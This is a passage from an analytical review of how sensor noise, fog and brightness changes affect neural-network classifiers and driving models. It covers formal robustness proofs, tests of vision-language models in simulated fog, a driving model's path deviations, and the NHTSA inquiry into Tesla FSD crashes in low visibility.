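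For this network, exhaustive testing would provide the same guarantee. The 32 samples have about 206 million noisy versions in total, and an ordinary computer can run such a small network on all of them. Naseer compared nuXmv with exhaustive testing for ranges of up to ±7% and found testing faster, although its time and memory use grew more steeply with the range. Proof becomes necessary when the noise can take any value, not just whole percentages, or when there are many more inputs. With 100 inputs, a range of ±11% has about $10^{136}$ combinations of whole percentages.

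Whether 11% is enough depends on how accurately a laboratory measures gene activity, and *FANNet* gives no figure for that. If the errors on the five genes are independent and normal, their standard deviation can't exceed about 3.6% for all five to stay within 11% in 99% of samples. With a standard deviation of 10%, all five would stay within range in only about a fifth of samples. An error outside the range might not change the class, but the proof no longer applies. The 3.6% limit would also have to hold for weakly active genes, where the constant part of the measurement error is largest relative to the gene's activity. Repeated measurements of the same blood samples would show whether the errors are small enough.

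### FANNet+ and the limits of its speed

Naseer, Hasan and Shafique (2023), in *Scaling Model Checking for DNN Analysis via State-Space Reduction and Input Segmentation*, introduced FANNet+, which no longer creates a separate state for every noise combination. It represents the noise by a symbol and adds the limits on that symbol to the property the model checker must prove. States that lead to the same class can then merge, so a network with two classes needs only three states. This step involves no approximation, so the proofs remain valid. For the heart-disease network, the average time at the largest noise range fell from over 24 hours to about 15 seconds. The biggest speed-up was about 8,000-fold.

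The heart-disease network, which has three hidden layers and 622 parameters, classified 36 of 42 test patients correctly. Its noise tolerance is below 1%. Noise of up to 2% on the four continuous inputs can change the answer for five of those 36 patients, and noise of up to 10% can change it for 13. The blood-pressure monitor in the earlier example was off by at least 3%, so ordinary instrument error could plausibly change some diagnoses.

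FANNet+ also handles larger networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Each has 13,305 parameters, about 80 times as many as the leukaemia network. For these networks, FANNet+ looks for violations of safety rules over large ranges of inputs, such as an intruding aircraft's distance and speed, instead of measuring noise tolerance.

FANNet+ first checked inputs at regular steps and found no violations. It then let some inputs vary freely while fixing the others at random values from each part of their range, and this search found violations. Because the fixed values leave gaps, the search cannot prove that a network has no violations, and FANNet+ never reports these networks as safe. Its proofs about noise extend only as far as the heart-disease network, which has about four times as many parameters as the leukaemia network.

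### Which class and which inputs are fragile

In the leukaemia study, almost all the errors were AML samples classified as ALL. About 70% of the training samples were ALL, and Naseer suggests that the network therefore learned a boundary closer to the AML samples. The heart-disease data were more balanced, at 55% to 45%, and the errors went in both directions, though still more often towards the larger class.

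Counting counterexamples is a crude way to measure such a bias, because a model checker returns whichever ones its search reaches first, and these may not be typical. A later version of FANNet avoids the problem by replacing nuXmv with Storm, a model checker that calculates probabilities. For the leukaemia network, the probability of a correct answer was 1 for noise of up to 11% and about 0.98 at 20%. Three of the 32 samples can change class at 20% noise. If the 0.98 is an average over the same samples, roughly one noise pattern in five, on average, changes the class of a given one of those three.

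The drop came entirely from the AML class, as Naseer's dissertation makes clear. The team's first publication of these results, in 2022, named one class in the text and another in a figure caption.

To test whether the imbalance in the training data caused the bias, Naseer trained ten networks on the full data and ten more after randomly deleting enough ALL samples to make the classes equal. The second group showed no bias at low noise. At high noise the bias reversed, and the networks began to misclassify ALL samples while still classifying AML samples correctly almost always. The balance of the training data therefore affects which class is fragile, but equal numbers did not make the classes equally robust. Deleting samples also left only about 22 to train on, and the smaller training set may itself have moved the boundary.

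Input node sensitivity describes how the network responds to noise on a single input. FANNet found no counterexample in which the fifth gene's reading was too high, which suggested that the network was insensitive to positive noise on that gene. FANNet+ also searched for five minutes but found far more counterexamples, including a few with positive noise on the fifth gene. The earlier result reflected a short search and did not prove that the network was insensitive to this noise.

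Storm also allowed a cleaner test, with noise on one gene at a time. Positive noise had the least effect on the fifth gene and the most on the third, and negative noise did the opposite. The class bias may explain this. If a higher reading for the fifth gene pushes the network towards AML, positive noise protects the fragile AML samples. It could cause an ALL sample near the boundary to be misclassified, but the test set seems to contain few such samples. A laboratory using this result to decide which genes to measure most precisely should therefore check each class separately.

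### Estimating probabilities by sampling

Calculating exact probabilities is too slow for larger networks, so Naseer developed QuanDA, which estimates them. It calculates the range of every unit in the network and divides each range into five segments. It then samples values from the segments of one layer, runs them through the network's weights and counts how often each unit in the next layer lands in each of its own segments. It uses these frequencies to weight the segments when it samples from that next layer, and so on to the output.

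One aim was to avoid assuming that a unit's values are spread evenly over its range. In the ACAS Xu networks, the values were unevenly spread after just one layer, even when the inputs were evenly spread, and some units output zero almost all the time.

QuanDA repeats the whole estimate $n$ times and averages the results. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, then limits the chance that the average is off by $t$ or more:

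$$P\big(|M_n - E(M_n)| \ge t\big) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

where $M_n$ is the average and $E(M_n)$ its expected value. Naseer chose a deviation of 0.05 and a confidence of 87%, which requires 547 repetitions. At 4.5 minutes each, they would take about 41 hours. A confidence of 99% would require 1,060.

Naseer notes that these confidence levels hold for individual layers and that no such bound is available for the network's final output, which is what a user wants to know. The inequality also bounds only the random variation between repetitions, so it doesn't cover an error that they all share. QuanDA appears to combine the probabilities of individual units without accounting for how they vary together, although all of them depend on the same five inputs. If that biases the estimate, more repetitions will not remove the bias.

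### A runway-object classifier

*Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) verifies a prototype Airbus classifier that sorts pictures taken from a taxiing aircraft into aircraft, vehicles, people and empty scenes. The network has about 8,000 hidden units and reads greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels. It classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly.

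They checked three kinds of change to pixel values, which run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Noise changes each pixel independently by up to a fixed amount. A brightness change adds the same value to every pixel, and a contrast change multiplies every pixel's difference from a mean of 0.2585 by the same factor. To express a brightness change, they placed an extra layer in front of the network, with one additional input that feeds into every pixel. This turns the question into an ordinary noise query, which their verifier Marabou and similar tools can answer.

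| Change allowed | Proved safe | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, ±0.1 | 1,073 | 24 | 0 |
| Brightness, ±0.5 | 958 | 139 | 0 |
| Contrast, ±10% | 1,103 | 42 | 0 |
| Contrast, ±50% | 839 | 306 | 0 |
| Noise, ±0.05 | 235 | 325 | 537 |
| Noise, ±0.1 | 14 | 829 | 254 |

The brightness and noise rows cover the 1,097 images whose analysis finished within 80 hours, and the contrast rows cover all 1,145. A single query could take up to 6.25 hours. The team skipped 59% of the brightness and noise queries because a counterexample at one level is also a counterexample at every higher level, and a proof at one level also holds at every lower level.

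Elboher and colleagues conclude that the network is much more sensitive to noise than to brightness or contrast. They find this reassuring because engineers can reduce camera noise but can't control the weather or the time of day. Their results support the ranking, but the comparison is uneven. The noise test lets 1,024 pixels change in the most harmful combination, which a real sensor would hardly ever produce, while the brightness test varies a single value. The small images also come from 224-by-224-pixel originals. If the resizing averages neighbouring pixels, it reduces independent sensor noise about sevenfold before the image reaches the network.

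The contrast results have a use that the team doesn't mention. With $c$ for the factor and $\mu$ for the mean, the changed pixel is

$$c\,x + (1-c)\,\mu$$

which is the haze formula, with $c$ as the transmission and $\mu$ as the airlight. The 1,103 proofs for a 10% contrast change therefore also cover an even haze that replaces up to 10% of the light, provided that the airlight is as dark as 0.26. Daylight haze is brighter. With an airlight of 0.8, the same haze would add another 0.054 to every pixel, which is a brightness change. A proof that allowed both changes at once would cover this haze too, and Elboher and colleagues name that combination as future work. It would still treat all objects as equally distant and ignore the camera's tone curve.

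### Three audio classifiers

Pal and Johnson (2023), in *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers*, analysed three networks that read a sound as a sequence of measurements and carry a memory from one time step to the next. One network distinguishes white, pink and brown noise. The other two sort recordings of Japanese vowels from nine speakers into nine classes. One of these has a convolutional stage, which detects short patterns, before the memory stage.

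They allowed errors of 50% to 90% of the mean value, far more than most instruments produce, either at one time step or throughout the recording. The table gives the share of sequences that they report as proved robust when all features change:

| Network | One step, 50% | One step, 90% | All steps, 50% | All steps, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise colours | 98% | 63% | 80% | 8% |
| Vowels | 100% | 100% | 75% | 8% |
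| Vowels, convolutional | 97% | 97% | 66% | 0% |

A brief error is much less harmful than a lasting one, as expected of a network that combines many time steps. The convolutional network was more accurate on clean recordings (96.5% versus 93.5%), but fewer of its sequences passed at every noise level.

Some of the results can't be right if the noise limits mean the same thing throughout. With an error of 50% at all steps, 68% of sequences passed on the plain vowel network when only one feature could change, but 75% passed when all twelve could. Allowing more features to change can only make a proof harder. Perhaps the 50% was relative to a different mean in each test, so the errors differed in size.

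Pal and Johnson's printed rule for multiplying ranges also has a problem. These networks multiply pairs of internal values, so the verifier needs a range for each product. The rule multiplies the centres of the two ranges but carries over the deviations unchanged. Two values of 10 ± 1 have a product between 81 and 121, but the most natural reading of the rule gives 98 to 102. If their software follows that rule, its ranges are too narrow and some sequences it reports as robust may not be.

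### Network size and faulty proofs

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency expects verification to help manufacturers certify neural networks, but according to Elboher and colleagues, it considers current tools limited in the network sizes and kinds of property they can handle. Some recent work handles much larger networks. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) verifies two steering networks against altered camera images, each in under a second. One is a ResNet18, which has about 11 million parameters in its standard version. It met every specification, while the other network, NvidiaNet, failed one.

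A proof that takes a second on a network of this size probably covers a narrow set of images or one described by only a few unknowns. Having few unknowns needn't be a weakness, because an even haze has few, and the earlier haze proofs for speed-limit signs used just one. Readers can therefore infer little about a proof's strength from the size of the network unless they also know which images the proof covers.

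A verifier can also be wrong. In the ACAS Xu tests, the established tools Reluplex and Marabou both reported that one network satisfied a safety rule. FANNet+ found an input for which the network violated that rule, and Naseer confirmed the violation using Marabou's Python interface.

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found similar faults in programs that certify individual answers. These programs rely on an upper limit on how much the network can amplify a change in its input. Some estimate this limit with power iteration, which repeats a multiplication until the result settles and can stop below the true value. Suppose the winning score leads by 1.0 and the program estimates that a change in the input can alter this lead by at most 10 times the change's length. It will then certify the answer against any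 change shorter than 0.1. If the true factor is 11, the answer is safe only against changes shorter than about 0.091.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof that the program itself is correct. This removes one source of error, but the certificate still depends on the real sensor's noise staying within the limit someone chose.

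## What fog and sensor noise do to current systems

Proofs like those for the leukaemia and runway networks don't extend to models with billions of parameters that answer questions about full photographs or plan a car's path. Researchers test such models by altering their inputs and comparing the outputs. Most of the fog and noise in these tests is simulated, and some of it is much stronger or weaker than its label suggests.

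### Fog measured in metres

A vision-language model takes a picture and a written question and returns a written answer. Fauzan and Surya tested five such models with 2 to 5 billion parameters each, which is small by 2026 standards. In each of 1,000 photographs containing a vehicle or another outdoor object, they drew a red box around one object and asked the models to identify it from four options. They then added fog at eight levels, with visibility halving at each level from 250 m down to 1.95 m. One model ran on only the first 600 photographs and another on only the first 400.

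The table shows most of the results for one model, Qwen3-VL-2B. The transmissions are calculated for an object 13.8 m away, the median distance in these scenes. Confidence is the probability the model assigns to the option it picks. The last column comes from a separate run in which the model had a fifth option, answering that the image was too unclear to decide.

| Visibility | Transmission over 13.8 m | Accuracy | Mean confidence | "Too unclear" chosen |
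|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fog | 1 | 99% | 1.00 | 1% |
| 250 m | 0.81 | 98% | 0.99 | 3% |
| 62.5 m | 0.42 | 97% | 0.99 | 8% |
| 31 m | 0.18 | 92% | 0.97 | 18% |
| 15.6 m | 0.03 | 74% | 0.91 | 44% |
| 7.8 m | 0.001 | 38% | 0.82 | 85% |
| 1.95 m | almost 0 | 25% | 0.81 | 93% |

In all five models, accuracy stayed near its clean value as visibility fell to 62.5 m, and was halfway to chance (25%) at 12.1 to 15.9 m, depending on the model.

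At 62.5 m, the models still named nearly every object despite high relative noise. A dark surface of brightness 0.10 at the median distance registers as about 0.51, which is 400% too high. Fog brightens neighbouring dark pixels together, so the outlines survive, whereas independent errors of that size would destroy the picture.

The collapse in thicker fog is weaker evidence about the models. With a visibility of 7.8 m, the black and white parts of a pattern at the median distance differ by about a tenth of one level in an 8-bit image, so rounding erases the pattern. Only nearer objects remain visible. Fauzan and Surya didn't test people, so it isn't clear whether a person would have done much better.

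The distances in metres depend on a depth-estimation network whose scale nobody has checked on these photographs. They also apply only to objects as close as the ones photographed. By the haze formula, the halfway point for an object 50 m away would be at a visibility of roughly 45 to 60 m. The real figure is probably higher, because a distant object also covers fewer pixels and the boxed objects were probably closer than the median of their scenes. The "12 to 16 m" figure therefore does not establish a safe limit for a car.

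### Confidence and abstention

In the thickest fog, four of the five models were right no more often than on a blank image, yet their mean confidence was 0.68 to 0.84. When prompted to state their confidence as a number, the same four gave averages of 61% to 100%. Fauzan and Surya also showed the models a plain grey rectangle with a red box on it, and confidence was about the same, so this seems to be the level these models produce when an image contains no information.

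Confidence was still useful in moderate fog. At a visibility of 62.5 m, Qwen3-VL-2B's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, and at 15.6 m it still did so fairly well. At 1.95 m it was no better than chance. A fixed confidence threshold is also risky. Fauzan and Surya give figures for three models on images with visibility of 15.6 m or less, including a set with simulated water instead of fog. Answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 were correct only 45% to 50% of the time.

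The fifth model, SmolVLM2, is an exception because its confidence fell along with its accuracy. The exception is of limited value, since the model was already underconfident on clean images, with a confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 85%.

Changing how the models were asked for their confidence did not solve the problem. In a smaller test on 300 images, the researchers told the models to give a low number if the image was too unclear. With this instruction, Qwen3-VL-2B's average stated confidence in the thickest fog rose from 90% to 96%.

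Giving the models an option to abstain worked better. When they could answer "too unclear", the four confident models abstained on 85% to 97% of questions at a visibility of 7.8 m. When the option read "I don't know" instead, Qwen3-VL-2B abstained on only 53%, although the wording made little difference for two of the other models. SmolVLM2 chose "too unclear" for 96% of the clean photographs, so the option was useless for that model.

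Letting the models abstain also loses some correct answers. At a visibility of 31 m, the four models declined 18% to 26% of questions, although they answered 87% to 93% correctly when they had to choose.

The type of question matters even more than the wording. Fauzan and Surya also asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the boxed object was a bus. Half of the questions named the right object and half a wrong one. In the thickest fog the confident models answered "no" to nearly every question, with a confidence of 0.92 to 1.00, and almost never used the option to abstain. Accuracy was 50% only because "no" was correct for half of the questions. If a machine used such a model to check whether a shape in the fog was a pedestrian, it might get a confident "no" even when a pedestrian was there.

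These results come from five small models tested on one set of photographs with simulated fog, in a paper that has not been peer reviewed. Larger models may do better. Qwen3-VL-4B, the largest of the five, was the only confident model whose stated confidence dropped much, to 61%, but one model on 400 images is little evidence of a trend.

### ImageNet-C severities in metres

Hendrycks and Dietterich published ImageNet-C in 2019, and many researchers still use its method to test image models. It applies corruptions such as noise, blur and fog to ordinary photographs at severity levels from 1 to 5. The fog is a cloudy random pattern laid over the picture, and it generally gets stronger or rougher as severity increases.

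Fauzan and Surya translated these levels into visibility by finding, for each photograph, the physical fog that leaves the same contrast.

| Severity | Median equivalent visibility | Middle half of the photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 m | 70–174 m |
| 2 | 82 m | 51–132 m |
| 3 | 67 m | 40–112 m |
| 4 | 65 m | 40–112 m |
| 5 | 55 m | 33–96 m |

Even at severity 5, the models' accuracy was within a few percentage points of their accuracy on clean images. A benchmark that stops there would make these models look robust to fog, because it doesn't include fog thick enough to make them fail. The task was also easy, with four options and a box around the object, so a classifier choosing among a thousand classes could lose far more accuracy at the same severity.

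The table's rows overlap, so it is unreliable as a conversion chart. Severity 1 on one photograph can be thicker fog than severity 5 on another, mainly because the scenes differ in depth. The equivalent visibility fell steadily from level 1 to level 5 in only 52% of photographs.

The conversion also depends on how one measures contrast. Fauzan and Surya had planned to compare the overall spread of brightness in the two foggy pictures. That method gave 128 m for severity 1 and 152 m for severity 5, as if the fog were thinning, because the cloudy pattern adds its own variation. They then switched to measuring how strongly the foggy picture still follows the clean one, which is more sensible, but they chose this measure after seeing the first one fail.

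### A driving model in noise, darkness and fog

Alpamayo R1 is a driving model with 10 billion parameters. It uses camera images and the car's recent motion to plan a path for the next 6.4 seconds and write a sentence explaining the plan. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) altered the images in 1,996 recorded driving scenes in eight ways. On the unaltered images, the planned path was on average 2.00 m from the one the car actually took.

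| Change to the images | Rise in mean error | Explanations that changed | Paths that moved by more than "5 m" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, σ = 10 | 0.01 m | 18.1% | 18.8% |
| Noise, σ = 30 | 0.07 m | 35.0% | 48.5% |
| Noise, σ = 50 | 0.15 m | 45.4% | 61.0% |
| Noise, σ = 70 | 0.30 m | 52.7% | 70.6% |
| Brightness × 0.4 | 0.05 m | 39.0% | 51.7% |
| Brightness × 1.6 | 0.06 m | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Light fog | 0.06 m | 16.9% | 18.1% |
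| Heavy fog | 0.09 m | 33.8% | 47.3% |

The mildest noise barely changed the mean error, but it changed the explanation in almost a fifth of the scenes. In one example, the explanation changed from keeping a distance from the car ahead to staying in the lane because nothing needed attention. Priyadershi and Frtunikj counted any changed word as a change, but they report that 98.9% of the changed explanations named a different action or object, so few were just reworded.

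The "5 m" in the last column is a threshold for the straight-line length of the whole list of changes, which covers 64 points along the path. Priyadershi and Frtunikj write that paths exceeding it have moved far enough to leave several lanes at highway speed. But if every point moves by the same amount, a total of 5 m is only 5/√64, or about 0.6 m per point.

The paper's other numbers support this reading. Averaged over all eight conditions, the clean path is 2.0 m from the true path and the altered one 2.1 m, so the two can't be more than 4.1 m apart on average. The paper's mean deviation of about 10 m is therefore impossible as an average distance per point but unremarkable as the length of the whole list. A shift of 0.6 m can still matter near a kerb or a parked car. Some of it may lie along the road, in which case the car brakes slightly earlier or later but stays in its lane.

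The link between explanations and paths remains after the same correction. The path moved by the equivalent of 2.7 m per point where the explanation changed and 0.5 m where it didn't. A changed explanation therefore works as a partial alarm. It caught 65% of the paths that moved by more than "5 m" and went off for 10% of the others. But a car on the road has no clean image to compare with, so this alarm can't yet run outside the laboratory.

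It is unclear how much of the change the noise caused, because the model chooses its words partly at random. The researchers used the same sequence of random numbers for every run, so an unaltered image always gives the same sentence. But when two words are almost equally likely, a tiny shift in their probabilities can change which one the same random number selects, and that word affects the rest of the sentence. Running the clean images again with different random numbers would show how often the explanation changes without any noise, but Priyadershi and Frtunikj don't report that comparison.

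A second set of runs in the same paper suggests that this also matters for the path. These runs compared the model with and without explanations to test whether the explanations help planning. With explanations, the mean error at σ = 30 was 1.97 m, lower than both the 2.01 m on clean images and the 2.07 m at σ = 30 in the main test. If the error under the same condition can differ by 0.10 m between two evaluations, a rise of 0.06 m in light fog is hard to interpret, even with a small p-value.

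The noise Priyadershi and Frtunikj added is also stronger than the "typical" sensor noise they describe. Their σ = 10, on what seems to be an 8-bit scale, is about seven times the noise of the example camera in good light and close to its noise in a hundredth of that light. They added the noise to each image independently, which leaves out the blotches and tints that real processing creates. The model's tolerance of this noise is encouraging for night driving, but it may not carry over to a real camera at night.

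The paper's fog coefficients don't match its visibility figures. It gives a coefficient of 0.3 as about 500 m of visibility and 0.7 as about 100 m, but as extinction coefficients per metre, these would mean visibilities of 13 m and 5.6 m. A different unit wouldn't resolve the mismatch, because reducing visibility from 500 m to 100 m takes five times the extinction, while 0.7 is only 2.3 times 0.3.

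Perhaps the coefficients are the share of light that the fog replaces, applied equally across the picture. If so, 0.3 would be correct only for objects 46 m away at 500 m visibility, and 0.7 only for objects 31 m away at 100 m visibility. Nearer objects would look too foggy and farther ones too clear. Without the code, "light fog" and "heavy fog" are best treated as two unlabelled strengths, like the severities in ImageNet-C.

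None of six standard filters, including smoothing and JPEG compression, reduced the deviation by a statistically significant amount when used to clean up the images first. They reduced large deviations but increased small ones, so a car that always applied them could do worse on the mildly degraded images it encounters most often.

### A drone detector trained on fog

Training on foggy images is the obvious remedy, and Levy Birkental and colleagues tested it on a network that finds drones in video. They trained one copy on clear images and another on an equal mix of clear and foggy ones. They scored each copy by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the network finds the drones more reliably and draws more accurate boxes around them.

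| Fog coefficient | Trained on clear images | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|
| No fog | 0.567 | 0.515 |
| 0.05 | 0.373 | 0.496 |
| 0.09 | 0.088 | 0.408 |
| 0.14 | 0.022 | 0.093 |

Training with fog lowered the score in clear air by 9% but raised it at every fog level. In fog, the network trained in clear air mostly missed drones, but when it found one, its bounding box was about as accurate as in clear air.

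Levy Birkental and colleagues conclude that most of the loss happens in "light-to-moderate" fog. Their formula suggests a different explanation. In place of the distance to each object, it uses

$$d = \sqrt{\max(\text{rows},\, \text{columns})} - 0.04\,\rho$$

where ρ is the number of pixels from the centre of the image. For a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, $d$ is 43.8 at the centre and about zero in the corners. The lightest fog, with a coefficient of 0.05, therefore lets through only 11% of the light at the centre, which is where the camera operators kept most of the drones. The heaviest lets through 0.2%. So the steep loss at the first step is a response to fog that is already thick, and the test says almost nothing about thin fog.

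Comparing each drone's size with its position in the frame confirmed that this pattern was unrelated to real depth. In fog that was equally dense across the frame, the clear-trained network scored 0.492 at the lowest coefficient and 0.114 at the highest. These scores were well above those in the main test, as expected with less fog over the drones.

The benefit of fog training is harder to judge because the second network trained on the same ten fog levels and centre-heavy pattern that the test used. It may have learned to find faint drones in general or only to undo this pattern, and a test on real fog would be needed to tell. The training data also included many images in which fog almost completely hid the drone, which may partly explain the loss in clear air.

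### Classification from a handful of photons

Training with the right noise can achieve far more when engineers can also redesign the sensor. *Machine vision with small numbers of detected photons per inference* (Ma, Laydevant and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sorts small pictures of clothing into ten classes. It was right 73% of the time with an average of 4.9 detected photons per picture, and 82% of the time with 17. On handwritten digits, it was right 86% of the time with 8.6 photons and 97% of the time with 29.

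An ordinary camera can't come close to this. Ma and colleagues simulated a camera whose only noise was shot noise and found that information about the class fell rapidly once a picture had fewer than about 10,000 to 100,000 photons. Each picture has 784 pixels, so that is roughly 13 to 130 photons per pixel, or shot noise of 28% to 9%. At 1,000 photons per picture, a person could hardly tell a pullover from a shirt.

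Their system takes no picture. It shines between 3 and 32 patterns of light through the object, one after another, and a detector registers only whether at least one photon arrived. If λ photons arrive on average, the detector clicks with probability

$$1 - e^{-\lambda}$$

so an average of one photon gives a click 63% of the time. A small network then picks the class from the list of clicks. During training, the software simulated these random clicks and adjusted the light patterns and the network together, so that each click would carry as much information as possible about the class.

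Each measurement in this system is almost random, yet the classification is often right. The amount of noise on each input is therefore a poor predictor of accuracy when the designers chose the measurements to suit the noise. A car's camera doesn't allow that choice, because it cannot project a chosen set of patterns onto a distant street and measure the results. Ma and colleagues also describe versions that work with incoming light alone, but only in simulation. Later processing also cannot restore information that the optics failed to capture.

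### A gas sensor in which 0.2% is a lot

In a study of gas sensors, by contrast, noise that sounds negligible ruined the classifier's results. *Real-time, noise and drift resilient formaldehyde sensing at room temperature* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes sensors whose electrical resistance changes by about 15% in air with one part per million of formaldehyde. Ammonia at the same concentration changes it by almost the same amount, so the classifier has to tell the gases apart by how the reading changes over time. The researchers added random noise to recorded readings from an array of four sensors and tried two ways of describing each reading's curve.

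The first method used the rate at which each reading changed. With the sensors' own noise of only 0.005%, it identified three gases with up to 97.5% accuracy. With 0.05% noise, no version exceeded 80%, and with 0.2% noise, accuracy dropped to 50%, compared with 33% for guessing.

In one 30-second stretch, formaldehyde changed the reading by 0.026 percentage points per second and ammonia by 0.016, so the two gases differed by 0.3 points at the end. If the software subtracts the first reading from the last, noise of 0.2 points on each reading gives an error of 0.28 points in the result. The noise on each reading is just over 1% of the sensor's full response of 15%, but the resulting error is nearly 100% of the difference the classifier uses to distinguish the gases.

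The other method, which used the average level of the reading and its slowest variation, still reached 92.1% accuracy at 0.2% noise from only one second of observation. Chen and colleagues present that figure as a sign of resilience, and it is one compared with 50%. With longer observations, which average out more noise, the method stayed above 90% accuracy at 2% noise.

Sensor drift shifts the average level but not the rate of change. To withstand drift as well as random noise, Chen and colleagues had to drop the average level and use only the variation around it, and accuracy then fell to a little over 80% at 0.1% noise. The same four sensors can therefore be robust to random noise or to drift, depending on what the software calculates from their readings, but making them robust to both means giving up some robustness to each.

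These accuracies are probably somewhat too high. The training and test examples were short stretches taken at random from the same recordings, so many may have overlapped. The tests also used dry air and one gas at a time.

### The Tesla investigation

The clearest case so far on public roads involves Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes but requires the driver to pay attention. On 17 October 2024, the US road-safety agency NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering about 2.4 million vehicles, into four crashes that happened after cars using the system had entered areas of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One car struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash reportedly injured someone. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists the questions under investigation, including whether the system can detect poor visibility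 and respond properly.

In March 2026 the agency upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis of 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA (2026) counts nine crashes, one of them fatal. It also describes the suspected defect more narrowly, as a failure of the software that should detect when fog, glare or other poor visibility has degraded the camera system's performance, and then warn the driver. Fauzan and Surya's models had much the same fault, though they are a different kind of system.

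According to *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026), a Reuters report in Malay Mail, NHTSA was also checking six more incidents. In many of the crashes the agency had reviewed, the system had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla introduced the degradation software in mid-2021, when it began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone.

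Tesla did not immediately answer Reuters' request for comment, and its position is known mainly through NHTSA. Tesla has updated the software, and its analysis concluded that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine incidents if the cars had been running it. NHTSA plans to examine how well the update works and how many cars have received it.

NHTSA is still investigating the defect described in its files and has not established that it exists. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that the agency "found" that the system fails to warn drivers, but Reuters reports that the data "raises concerns" that it does. NHTSA must conduct an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall, but the analysis can also end without one.

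Calculating a crash rate from these nine crashes would require knowing how far cars drove with the system on in poor visibility, and judging that rate would require a comparison with human drivers in the same conditions. The true number of crashes may also be higher, since Electrek writes that the agency suspects under-reporting. The public files don't show what the cameras recorded or how the network classified it, so it's unclear whether an object was invisible in the image or visible and misclassified.

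The latest official step appears to be NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July in which the agency asks Tesla for more data. According to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news item based on Electrek's reporting, the letter contains 24 requests with a deadline of 12 August. One is for everything connected with an internal Tesla document about radar, whose title translates roughly as "radar saves us". Another concerns a 2024 change that turned the system's warning from red to yellow and removed its sound. No recall or decision to close the case seems to have followed by early October 2026.

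### Average accuracy and individual answers

Most of these studies report averages, and an average can hide changes in individual answers. If a classifier is right on a share $a$ of clean inputs and a share $b$ of noisy ones, the share $f$ whose answers switch between right and wrong lies in the range

$$|a - b| \;\le\; f \;\le\; \min(a + b,\; 2 - a - b)$$

Qwen3-VL-2B was right on 99% of clean photographs and 97% at ImageNet-C's fog severity 5. Those averages are enough to show that between 2% and 4% of its answers switched between right and wrong. SmolVLM2 was right on 85% in both conditions, but anywhere from none to 30% of its answers could have switched. In Cidon and colleagues' comparison of phones, accuracy was around 60%, so up to about 80% of answers could have switched. They observed 14% to 17%, which we couldn't have calculated from the averages.

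The formula leaves out inputs that move from one wrong class to another. Those changes don't affect accuracy, but they can affect a machine that brakes for some classes and not for others.

Averages hide even more when the output is a number or a path. In the driving study, the mildest noise raised the mean error by 1 cm, but it moved almost a fifth of the planned paths by more than the equivalent of 0.6 m per point. Some paths moved closer to the one the car had taken and others moved away from it, so the changes in error nearly cancelled.

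Researchers who test a classifier on clean and altered copies of the same images already have the data to report two extra numbers, the share of answers that went from right to wrong and the share that went from wrong to right.
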